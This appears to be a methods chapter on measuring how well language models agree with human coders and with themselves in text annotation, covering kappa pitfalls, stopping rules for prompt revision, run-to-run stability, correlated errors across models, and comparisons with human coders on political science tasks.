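Each overall κ is higher than all three κ values it summarises. This can happen when researchers put labels for several questions into one table. Suppose two coders agree on 90% of sessions for each of three questions, and would agree on 65% by chance. Each κ is then (0.90 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.71.

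Pooling the questions gives a table of 240 labels. Observed agreement is still 0.90, but the formula for chance agreement now treats every label as if it could have come from any question. It therefore allows for many chance mismatches between intent labels and topic labels, which no coder could produce. Each question supplies a third of the labels, so chance agreement falls to 3 × (1/3)² × 0.65 = 0.22. κ rises to (0.90 − 0.22) / 0.78 = 0.87, even though the coders agree on no more sessions than before.

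The published figures fit this explanation, since pooling reproduces all four overall values to within 0.01 if chance agreement averages about 0.68 within each question. Under that assumption, an overall κ of 0.78 would mean an average of only about 0.47 on the separate questions, compared with 0.74 for the two people. The starting value of 0.70 would mean an average near 0.28, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.45 to 0.55 at which follow-up, the hardest question, began. The held-out figures may therefore come from a different calculation. Checking this would require separate held-out results for each question, which the researchers did not keep.

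In the later conference version, Chen, Yuan and colleagues corrected the standard deviation to 0.12 and dropped the claim. They describe the model's κ of 0.78 as still below the human κ of 0.89. This comparison is still uneven because the model's κ measures agreement with consensus labels, while the human κ measures agreement between two individuals.

### How much of a change is noise

In the preprint, Chen and colleagues suggest that further revision is unlikely to help after two successive rounds in which κ rises by less than 0.02. With 80 texts, a rule this fine mostly responds to noise. Suppose a model matches the human label on 87% of texts and chance agreement is 0.40, so κ is 0.78. Its standard error, the typical variation from one sample of texts to another, is approximately

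√(0.87 × 0.13 / 80) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.063

One additional match raises κ by (1 / 80) / 0.60 = 0.021, so a gain below 0.02 means the new version gained no matches.

Testing both versions on the same texts reduces the standard error of the change in κ, because a text that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. If exactly one version is right on six of the 80 texts, the standard error is √6 / (80 × 0.60) = 0.051, compared with 0.089 if each version had a separate sample. Even 0.051 is more than twice the 0.02 in the rule.

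Suppose every new version changes the result on six texts. If the versions are not improving, the rule stops the work within five rounds 81% of the time. If each version is truly better by one text, which would add about 0.10 to κ over five rounds, the rule still does so 58% of the time.

Noise can also look like regression. When Codex continued past its best version, its overall κ went from 0.93 to 0.92, back to 0.93 and then to 0.91. In the last version, κ for follow-up fell from 0.83 to 0.75. If chance agreement on follow-up was near the 0.68 estimated above, that drop amounts to agreement on about two fewer sessions.

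Choosing the version with the highest score biases that score upward, which Fang and colleagues call the winner's curse. Among ten equally good versions with independent errors in their scores, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 0.063, that adds about 0.10 to κ. Versions tested on the same texts share part of their error, so if each pair of versions codes six texts differently, the expected bias is about 0.06. That is enough to make a model 0.05 below the human level appear to have reached it.

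The agents' held-out scores were 0.15 to 0.21 lower than their development scores. Selection alone probably does not explain this drop. The agents also wrote rules to fit particular sessions, which raised the development scores of all later versions.

A small sample can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, a 2026 study of prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim, two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right. On 120 held-out examples, they differed by more than eight percentage points.

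### Refining guidelines on ten documents

Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, tested an automatic revision loop with explicit stopping rules. Models marked the names of diseases, chemicals, genes and similar things in summaries of biomedical papers. A model's label counted as a match only if it had exactly the same words and category as the human label.

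1. The model codes ten development documents under the current guidelines.
2. A program computes F1 against the human labels. The loop ends if F1 is at least 0.90, or if the latest revision brought no gain, in which case the program discards that revision.
3. The program groups the errors and selects the most common type.
4. The model compares these errors with cases it coded correctly and explains the difference.
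5. It turns the explanation into a general rule with an exception, adds the rule to the guidelines, and starts again.

In one run, GPT-5 missed seven general disease terms, often because they appeared in lists of a patient's symptoms, such as "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". Under the new rule, the model had to mark each condition in such a list, and the number of missed terms fell to one. The rule also caused the model to make a new error, marking "copper accumulation", which the human coders had left out.

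Kim and colleagues measured F1 on 100 other documents from each of three collections.

| Collection | Model | Short prompt | With original guidelines | With refined guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NCBI Disease | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| NCBI Disease | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BC5CDR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
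| BC5CDR | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| BioRED | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| BioRED | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| BioRED | DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Supplying existing human-written guidelines raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.27. Refining those guidelines usually added only 0.01 to 0.03, though it added 0.05 for GPT-5 on BioRED. Four of the nine gains from refinement were significant at the 5% level in a one-sided bootstrap test, but only the gain for GPT-5 on BioRED would remain significant after a correction for nine tests.

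Both stopping rules depend on only ten documents, and Kim and colleagues warn that this makes them unstable. Five of the nine runs had only one round of refinement. A single unlucky result can end the loop, and an error that is common in the whole collection may not occur in those ten documents. Published agreement between people on NCBI Disease is about 87.5%, so a model could also code as consistently as they did and still miss the 0.90 threshold.

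### A higher score from a shortcut

A reliability score can also rise because a change makes the coding less informative. Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, had language models judge from quotations whether cognitive scientists treat certain mathematical models as descriptions of the brain or only as useful tools. The scale ran from 0 to 100 and was divided into seven bands, with the position within a band showing how strong the evidence was. An agent made more than fifty attempts to improve the prompt over twelve versions, using a reliability score that combined the intraclass correlation with α.

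The fifth version reached 0.81 on held-out quotations. The researchers then noticed that the models were giving nearly every quotation the midpoint of its band, which made agreement easy but left the finer scale unused. They added a check that rejected any prompt that made this more frequent. They also removed an instruction that named the most common band as the default and hints about how often each band should occur. The final score of 0.76 was lower but a better measure of whether the models were following the codebook.

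The last search began with a score of 0.768. The agent accepted one clarification, which raised the score to 0.791, and rejected the next three edits, which scored 0.789, 0.775 and 0.774. It then declared a plateau. With 151 quotations, the 0.002 difference between the accepted clarification and the first rejected edit is far too small to show which was better.

The search had levelled off, but nobody knows how close it came to the level of agreement between human coders, because a single expert had coded all the reference quotations. The researchers had also scored almost every version on the held-out sample of 50, so the sample could influence what they changed next.

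### Automated prompt optimisation

Researchers can also use general-purpose programs that search for better prompts. OPRO shows a model the results of earlier prompts and asks it to propose a new one. MIPROv2 searches over both instructions and worked examples. Automatic Prompt Optimization has a model describe what went wrong and edit the prompt accordingly. These methods need labelled texts to score each attempt. Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization replaces the labels with a model's judgement of which output is better.

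The gains for text coding have been small and unreliable. *Measuring Social Integration Through Participation*, a 2026 study of interviews with displaced Karelians, used a model to categorise the organisations and hobbies they mentioned. Two other models examined its errors and wrote 20 new prompts. Only seven of these did better than the original prompt on held-out items. Their average gain was four points of F1, which overstates the benefit because it excludes the other 13.

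People do not reliably improve prompts without labels either. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), 20 people revised a prompt for a five-category task by reading the output of a now-outdated model. After at least four revisions, accuracy had risen for nine, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. It rose for six of the ten people who reviewed 50 texts per round, but only three of the ten who reviewed 10. The second group rated their satisfaction and their prompts' improvement slightly higher, though not significantly. A researcher's sense that the prompt is nearly finished is therefore weak evidence of convergence. Four automatic methods, using the roughly ten examples each person had labelled, did no better.

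New information from experts seems to matter more than extra rounds. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started from an early codebook with 29 kinds of teaching move, plus "none". Six models coded 4,032 tutor statements, and the researchers compared the models' combined labels with the consensus of two experts.

| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
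| Revised by a model alone | 53.1% |
| Revised by the experts over six months | 57.8% |
| Revised by a model, using experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% |
| Revised by a model, using experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |

In the most successful method, each expert labelled and explained 60 statements on which the models had disagreed, which took just under three hours. A model then rewrote the codebook from those explanations. Two automatic optimisers that worked without expert labels did worse than the early codebook. A team that stopped when the model's revision without expert input brought no gain would have ended at 53%, when at least 65% was possible.

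The three hours understate the total effort, because the experts had already spent six months learning the task. The comparison may also underrate their own codebook, because they did not revisit agreed labels, so some reflect an earlier understanding of the categories.

### Comparing stopping rules

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a fixed score | Kim and colleagues: F1 of 0.90 | The score may be higher than people reach, or too low for the study |
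| Stop at a plateau | Chen and colleagues: two gains below 0.02 | Small samples cannot detect such changes, and the plateau may be low |
| Stop at the human level | Chen and colleagues: human agreement as a natural limit | A lucky round can reach it first |
| Stop when only ambiguous texts remain | Nakamura and colleagues: clearer instructions no longer help | Someone has to decide which texts are ambiguous |

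The first three rules depend on a score, so they are only as reliable as the sample used to calculate it. The last rule is closest to the researcher's decision about whether another change in the wording could help. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reviewing texts on which models disagree, because these are more likely than random texts to reveal gaps in the codebook. They found that once the coding rules were clear, prompting techniques such as giving the model a role made relatively little difference.

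A researcher can make the last rule less subjective by counting a text as ambiguous only if two people coding it independently gave it different labels. If most of the model's remaining errors are on texts where people agreed, it is too soon to stop. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, 38% of the remaining errors involved students whose intent was ambiguous, and the human coders had often disagreed on those sessions too. Another 22% came from sessions where the student's intent changed partway through. Better wording would do little to fix these errors, but coding each message separately might help.

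No single stopping rule is reliable on a small sample. A reasonable approach is to set a maximum number of rounds in advance, stop earlier if the remaining errors are mostly on texts that people disagree on, and use the score to check both decisions.

### Measuring the final version

Fang and colleagues propose dividing the labelled texts into three parts. Researchers use 10% to 20% to explore, including reading errors and rewriting the prompt as often as they like. They use 40% to 60% to compare a fixed set of candidate prompts and select one. They use the remaining 20% to 30% to calculate the final agreement figure, and they don't change the prompt after seeing it.

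With 300 labelled texts, this leaves between 60 and 90 for the final measurement. With 75 texts and the agreement rates used above, the 95% interval for κ is about ±0.13, a margin larger than most of the gains in this section. A team with only one serious candidate can skip the selection stage and use its texts for the final measurement.

The researcher can instead use fresh texts in every round. Each score is then free of overfitting, because the researcher wrote the prompt before anyone looked at those texts. If the researcher tests only the newest version on each sample, κ may rise just because the new texts are easier. Running the previous version on the same texts avoids this problem and adds little expense. Human coding is more expensive, and it has to continue in every round.

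A sound procedure combines the two approaches.

1. Before the first round, draw a random final sample that is large enough for the margin the study needs, and set it aside.
2. Revise the codebook and prompt on other texts. Include texts on which models disagree when looking for problems, but measure progress on random ones, since the disputed texts are harder than average.
3. Test the old and new versions on the same fresh texts in each round, and record every version tried.
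4. Choose one version and fix the codebook, prompt, model and settings.
5. Have at least two people code the final sample independently with the finished codebook.
6. Run the model once on that sample, and report human–human and model–human agreement, the interval for the difference, and the number of texts with readable answers.

Drawing the final sample before the revisions begin ensures that it isn't used to make them. Waiting to code it until the revisions are finished ensures that people and the model follow the same rules.

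Some recent projects already take part of this approach. *CALICO* (2026), a system that includes four prompt optimisers, evaluates the first and last prompts on its held-out texts only once. In *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of software written by AI, the researchers excluded the 166 instructions they had read while refining their codebook and reported κ on the other 512. That κ, 0.808, was between two models. A separate check of 55 instructions by one person gave 0.71 with one model and 0.72 with the other.

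If the final result is disappointing, the team can return to revising. But the final sample then becomes a development sample, and the next version needs a new final sample.

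## Agreement of a model with itself and with other models

A final agreement figure usually comes from one run of one version of a model. A second run on the same passages may produce different labels, and the provider may later replace the model. Researchers therefore also measure how well a model agrees with itself and with other models. These comparisons cost little because they need no human labels.

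### Why the same text can get different labels

A language model produces text, including one-word labels, in small units called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40% for a passage about a congestion charge. If the program samples from these probabilities, about four runs in ten will produce "no". A lower temperature setting makes the most probable token even more likely.

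At temperature zero the model should always choose the most probable token, but labels can still vary between runs. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, trace some of this variation to the hardware. Graphics processors run many calculations in parallel with rounded numbers, and the resulting small differences can change the label of a borderline text.

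*AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had three models code German survey answers twice at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Only one returned identical labels, though the intraclass correlation between runs was above 0.93 for the other two. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) found that three models run on the researchers' own hardware became less stable as the temperature rose. GPT-4, accessed through its provider's service, instead varied about as much at temperature zero as at higher settings.

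Prompt wording can matter more than either. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* had GPT-4o mini, now outdated, sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, using 20 prompts that differed in wording but not in meaning. At temperature zero, accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% across the prompts. A team that had written only one of them would not have known where in that range its prompt fell.

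The order of the options can also affect a model's answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models choose the better of two chatbot answers, which were shown in random order with a prompt that warned against position bias. All nine still favoured the answer labelled A. A researcher can test for this by shuffling the categories in the prompt and coding the same texts again.

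### Repeated runs, paraphrases and vote shares

Barrie and colleagues' prompt stability score treats runs or prompts as if they were coders. In one form, a model codes up to 500 texts 30 times with the same prompt, and Krippendorff's α measures agreement across the runs. In the other, a separate program paraphrases the prompt, and α measures agreement across the versions. Barrie and colleagues suggest 0.8 as a rough reference point.

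They tried the score on twelve tasks, mainly with GPT-3.5. Most tasks were stable when the prompt stayed the same, but on seven of them α fell below 0.8 or varied widely even with fairly close paraphrases of the prompt. For survey answers about the country's most important issue, removing labels in the wrong format solved most of the problem. For predicting votes from profiles that left out party and ideology, this made little difference, probably because the profiles contained too little information. The intervals around these scores are probably too narrow, because the bootstrap draws individual labels instead of whole texts, and the 30 labels for one text are closely related.

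The vote share, which is the proportion of runs in which the model labels a passage yes, shows which texts are unstable, while a coefficient does not. Suppose a model gives each of 90 tax passages the same label in every run and splits evenly between yes and no on another ten. Two runs will agree on about 95 of the 100 passages. The ten unstable passages are the ones with vote shares near one half.

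Tai, Bentley and colleagues (2024) used vote shares in an early study of deductive coding, *An Examination of the Use of Large Language Models to Aid Analysis*. They had GPT-3.5 code three interview excerpts 160 times for five codes, logging out between runs. Three people coded the same excerpts separately.

| Excerpt and code | Yes after 5 runs | After 40 runs | After 160 runs | People who found the code |
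|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, persistence | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.59 | None |
| 1, identity as a researcher | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.09 | Two of three |
| 2, autonomy | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.79 | All three |
| 3, interest in science | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.33 | At least one |

The shares levelled off after about 40 runs. The running share of heads in a series of coin tosses does the same, because each new toss changes the average less, so levelling off is not the sign of reliability that the researchers take it to be. The standard error of a share near 0.6 is about 0.08 after 40 runs and 0.04 after 160. More runs give a more precise estimate of the model's usual answer, but that answer can differ from the human coders' answer. In the first excerpt, the model usually answered "no" to a code that two of three people had found.

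*Introducing HALC* (2025) coded 100 comments 50 times with each prompt and concluded that five repetitions were enough to evaluate a prompt. Evaluating a prompt takes fewer runs than estimating a vote share because the result is averaged over 100 comments, while a vote share describes a single text.

Researchers disagree about the right temperature for testing whether a model agrees with itself. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) argues that consistency means little at temperature zero, where a label may recur only because the program always takes the most probable token. Repeated runs at a higher temperature show how much probability the model gives a label. But if the researcher will code the full collection at temperature zero, only a test at zero shows how much those labels would change in a second run.

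### A stable coder can be wrong

Suppose Anna finds mentions of taxes in 30 of 100 passages. A model labels a passage yes whenever it contains "tax", so it finds 15 of her 30 and adds 15 figurative uses, such as a "taxing" winter. Every run gives the same labels, so κ between runs is 1. The model matches Anna on 70 passages, and its κ with her is 0.29. If the model also swapped the codes for yes and no in every run, κ between runs would still be 1, but κ with Anna would be −0.21.

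High self-agreement therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum level of model–human agreement, but low self-agreement limits how high it can be. When two runs give a passage different labels, at most one of them can match Anna's. If two runs agree on 90% of passages, their average agreement with her is at most 95%.

*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends a stability test as a shortcut for judging whether a model can do the coding at all. The test can only rule a model out. Jain, Adeyinka and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, ran three models six times each on one interview and reported an average κ between runs of 0.84 to 0.91. No human coder took part, so the study cannot show whether the themes were right.

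The κ values are also hard to reconcile with how often the themes recurred across runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent model, but none of its six consensus themes appeared in more than five of its six runs. If a theme appears in some runs but not all, at most 10 of the 15 pairs of runs can agree on whether it is present. A κ of 0.91 must therefore come from some other way of matching themes.

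Researchers can use questions with known answers to measure how often a model is wrong when it gives the same answer repeatedly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed data from 53 students who drew 50 answers per question from older OpenAI models. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those stable answers were wrong. Its majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so stability was almost useless as a sign of accuracy. Text coding may be easier than graduate-level science, but researchers can run the same check wherever human labels exist.

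### Majority votes over runs

A researcher can run a model several times and keep the most common label. This reduces random variation, but it also favors the label the model tends to give, even when that label is wrong. If each run has a 60% chance of labeling a passage correctly, the majority of nine runs is correct 73% of the time, but if each run has only a 40% chance, the majority is correct 27% of the time.

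The gains are therefore small when most errors are systematic. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score 60 interviews with mathematics teachers on four themes and compared the scores with a consensus of two experts.

| Prompt | κ, one run | κ, majority of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions with examples | 0.43 | 0.37 |
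| Refined instructions with examples | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Refined instructions with examples and reasoning steps | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Better instructions and reasoning steps raised κ more than voting did. Voting raised κ for one theme from 0.20 to 0.49, but raw agreement rose only from 93% to 97%, a difference of two or three interviews. Tang and colleagues also use the votes to find unstable scores for a person to review. This may be the better use of voting, although a person who reviews only those scores will miss mistakes that are stable across votes.

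Voting over differently worded prompts addresses a larger source of variation. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, average agreement for GPT-4o mini was about 71% between two single prompts and about 95% between two majority votes of ten prompts each. If both votes drew on the same 20 prompts, they shared five on average, so two teams with entirely separate prompts would probably agree less. Voting also raised accuracy by about nine percent, which suggests some prompts had caused errors that the others avoided.

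### When the model changes

A provider can update or withdraw a model during a project. If a researcher codes speeches from the 2010s with one version and those from the 2020s with the next, a difference between the versions can look like a change in how politicians talk about taxes.

Keeping the same settings does not prevent this. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* reports that labels varied noticeably more from run to run after a switch from GPT-4 to GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7. In Ding's data, the students had not recorded the exact model versions, and nobody can now recover them. Ding repeated one comparison with dated versions on 48 questions and again found GPT-4.1 more self-consistent than its smaller counterpart but no more accurate, which makes an unrecorded update a less likely explanation for the original result.

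A researcher can reduce the risk by coding the whole collection with one dated version of the model and saving every raw output. The researcher can also store a model with downloadable weights and run it again later, although different hardware may change a few labels. If a switch is unavoidable, both versions should code the same human-labelled sample. Comparing the versions only with each other would show how many labels changed, but not whether the new labels were more or less accurate.

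### Panels of models

Agreement between different models is a stronger test than agreement between repeated runs of one model, since two models may not share the same quirks. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compared seven models on six features of rituals, such as synchronous dancing, and found an average κ of 0.23 between models and 0.57 between people. Two models that give different labels cannot both be right, so low agreement between them is a clear sign of error.

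In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Flash each code 5,504 Reddit posts about AI companions, and kept any label that at least two of them chose. The average κ between models was 0.49 for whether the post concerned the user's own relationship with a bot, 0.47 for emotion and 0.60 for topic. When all three models differed, Fabes used GPT-4o's label because GPT-4o had matched the majority most often. This shows that GPT-4o was the most typical of the three but does not show that it was the most accurate.

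Fabes also coded 125 posts without seeing the models' labels, and about 87% of the codes matched. The sample deliberately included many posts on which the models had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary posts may be higher. But Fabes revised the codebook afterwards. Also, no second person coded the posts, so we can't compare this figure with agreement between humans. Nakamura and colleagues ran 13 models and had people code the same texts, so they could compare the two.

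Some researchers also use disagreement between models to refine a codebook. In *Between the Commits*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 classified a user's instructions to a coding agent. A person read the disagreements and, where they formed a pattern, clarified the codebook. One unclear case was "Go ahead with Phase A", which could be a request for something new or the continuation of an agreed plan. The samples contained 100 to 600 parts of instructions, and refinement stopped after three rounds.

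The two models agreed with each other at κ = 0.81 on held-out instructions, while each agreed with a person at about 0.71. The person coded only 55 items, so the 95% interval around 0.71 runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.84, and the difference could be due to chance. The 55 items also had a different mix of categories from the held-out instructions, because they included five from each of the 11 larger categories.

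The human check supports the codebook, but refining it only from disagreements leaves untouched any rule that both models misread in the same way.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Suppose two models each label 15% of passages wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of passages. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two coders with error rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have correlation ρ:

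both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

For a yes-or-no category, two models that are both wrong give the same label, so shared errors count as agreement.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Model–model agreement | Wrong labels among those agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 74.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 7.4% | 84.7% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 100% | 15.0% |

Agreement between the models rises by 25 points across the rows, although their accuracy stays the same. If Anna is also right 85% of the time and her errors are independent of theirs, each model agrees with her on 74.5% of passages in every row.

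Measured correlations between models' errors are well above zero. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of the excess may come from wrong answers that would seem plausible to anyone. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

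In the same study, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to text coding. The differences between model and human ratings correlated at about 0.65 between models. This probably overstates the models' shared error, because a mistake in the human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction.

Kohli's study largely avoids that problem because 100 people had labelled each item. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors, measured against the majority human label, had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent coders:

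k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

The nine models provided about as much information as two independent models. Panels of ten people, simulated from the human labels, provided as much as 4.0 to 5.8 independent people across three data sets. All nine models chose the same label for 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those labels differed from the human majority. The nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%.

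Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature left the effective number almost unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. However, every prompt variant Kohli describes kept the same basic task, and the main prompt named the three labels without defining them. Many of the errors that all nine models made came from overusing "contradiction", and a codebook might have prevented some of these. Most of the models are also now outdated.

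Choosing models from different companies reduces their correlation only slightly. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten models provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. A researcher who treats ten models' votes as ten independent observations will therefore report intervals that are too narrow.

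Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no human labels. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions revealed only some of these errors, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one does not contradict itself.

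Finding the remaining shared errors requires human labels for a random sample of the texts on which every model agrees. If a person agrees with the models on all 100 texts in such a sample, that person would probably disagree with them on fewer than 3% of all such texts.

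## How close current models come to human coders

Strong recent models often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, at least when the people work only from a written codebook. Much of the evidence comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who compared 13 models with three doctoral students (the paper's authors) on 14 political science tasks. They also recruited 165 crowd workers. Everyone used the same codebooks, and the students did not discuss the texts.

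### Fourteen political science tasks

Thirteen of the tasks come from articles in three leading political science journals. The other task was to code whether United Nations speeches present climate change as a security issue. It was meant to be hard, because this specialised concept was probably rare in the models' training data. For each task, Nakamura and colleagues chose one concept, drew 100 texts at random and wrote a yes-or-no codebook based on the article. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, a small model released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

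The students agreed much better on some concepts than on others.

| Concept | Krippendorff's α | Agreement between pairs of students |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 98.7% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93.3% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88.0% |
| Finance | 0.64 | 86.0% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 84.7% |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 87.3% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72.0% |
| Western dysfunction | 0.39 | 88.7% |
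| Fund allocation | 0.38 | 85.3% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90.0% |
| Art of rulership | 0.36 | 75.3% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64.0% |
| Enforcement of smoking bans | 0.22 | 70.0% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53.3% |

The researchers split the list in half and averaged α within each half. Every model except Mistral 7B fell within the ranges below.

| Average α | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
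|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with students | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Crowd workers agreed with the students much less than the models did. For each task, they coded the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least. On the climate security and fiscal policy texts where the models agreed most, a model matched a student 96% of the time, and a crowd worker matched a student 66% of the time. Crowd workers matched each other on only 60% of these texts, so many workers were probably not reading carefully.

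Whether 0.47 is close enough to 0.61 depends on the margin allowed. Omar and colleagues would let a model disagree with people up to 15% more often than people disagree with each other. For the first seven tasks, that requires an average α of about 0.55, so some of the recent models would fall short. For the other seven, about 0.17 would be enough, and all the recent models pass easily. Nakamura and colleagues base their conclusion on a comparison of averages, without such a margin.

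They acknowledge that codebooks rebuilt from articles may omit important distinctions, so they repeated the work with three detailed codebooks written by other researchers.

| Task | Students with each other | Original coders with each other | Strong models with original coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political texts, three categories | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Nostalgia in party politics | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 (GPT-5.5), 0.57 (Gemma 3-27B) |
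| Political violence in Pakistan, 12 categories | Not reported | One label per text | 0.64 (GPT-5.5), 0.67 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

On political violence, the students' average α with the original labels was 0.46, well below that of the two models. The models may be better than untrained people at applying a long codebook with many categories. But the data set dates from 2015, so the models could also have seen some of its labels in training.

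### Texts that divide people and models

The models tended to disagree with students on the same texts that students disagreed about among themselves. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one student at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched the left-out student on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they disagreed. On the remaining tasks, the models matched on 81% and 65%, respectively.

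The large drop shows that some texts are harder than others for both people and models. If all texts were equally difficult and coders made independent mistakes, the two figures in each pair would be the same, because a disagreement between Anna and Ben would give no information about whether the model would match Carla.

Models also disagreed more with each other on texts that divided the students. Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), measures this disagreement, where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the first seven tasks, it averaged 0.075 when the students were unanimous and 0.250 when they were not. A split of eleven models to two gives 0.26, so even where the students disagreed, most models often gave the same answer. A researcher who looks for ambiguous texts only where models disagree will therefore miss some that divide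 people.

Nakamura and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence of ambiguity in the texts or the rules, but it could also come from texts whose right answer is easy to miss. Suppose 65% of coders say a passage mentions a tax. The codebook may allow either answer, or the passage may mention a fuel duty near the end of a long paragraph and 35% of coders overlook it. In both cases, two randomly chosen coders agree 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time, so we cannot tell the cases apart from agreement figures alone.

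Subject specialists provide a partial test, since they should make fewer mistakes from not knowing the topic. Two specialists coded the climate texts and three coded the fiscal policy texts. For each task, they coded the same 20 texts as the crowd workers.

| Agreement | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 93.3% | 60.0% |
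| Students with each other | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Models with each other | 98.6% | 57.1% |
| Crowd workers with each other | 60.4% | 65.6% |
| Models with specialists | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| Students with specialists | 90.0% | 55.5% |

Models were bound to agree less with each other on the difficult texts, because the researchers chose the texts by how much the models disagreed. This selection did not guarantee a drop in agreement for specialists, yet theirs was as large as the students'. Expertise therefore did not settle the difficult texts, which supports the explanation that the texts are ambiguous. However, each task had only ten texts of each kind, and nobody asked the specialists whether they considered both answers defensible.

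### A clearer codebook

If unclear rules cause disagreement, clearer rules should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on documents from American deliberations during Cold War crises. Coders had to decide whether a text was about an adversary's domestic politics. The new codebook had sharper definitions, more explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for texts that mixed several subjects.

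The students' α rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on the same 100 texts. Most recent models also agreed more with the students, and several reached between 0.54 and 0.64. The small models Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complicated for them.

The students' gain may have come partly from something other than the wording. They wrote the new codebook themselves and had already coded the texts once, so they may have remembered some of the texts or developed a shared understanding that the codebook doesn't fully express. Neither explanation applies to the models. The study also randomly assigned some crowd workers to the new codebook and reports that their coding improved.

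Clearer rules can also raise agreement by replacing the original concept with a simpler one, but that probably did not happen here. Under the new codebook, the students disagreed with the original study's labels about as often as they disagreed with each other. If the new rules had changed the concept, the students would have agreed with each other but not with the original coders.

### Equal agreement and equal quality

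Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little empirical reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone. On a yes-or-no question, a model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is as accurate as they are, if errors are independent and people do better than chance. But this test is weak when people agree barely more often than chance. On emotive rhetoric, two students gave the same label to 53% of texts. A program that tossed a coin would match a student about 50% of the time, and 100 texts are too few to detect the difference. On negative campaigning, the same program would fall almost 49 percentage points below the level of human agreement.

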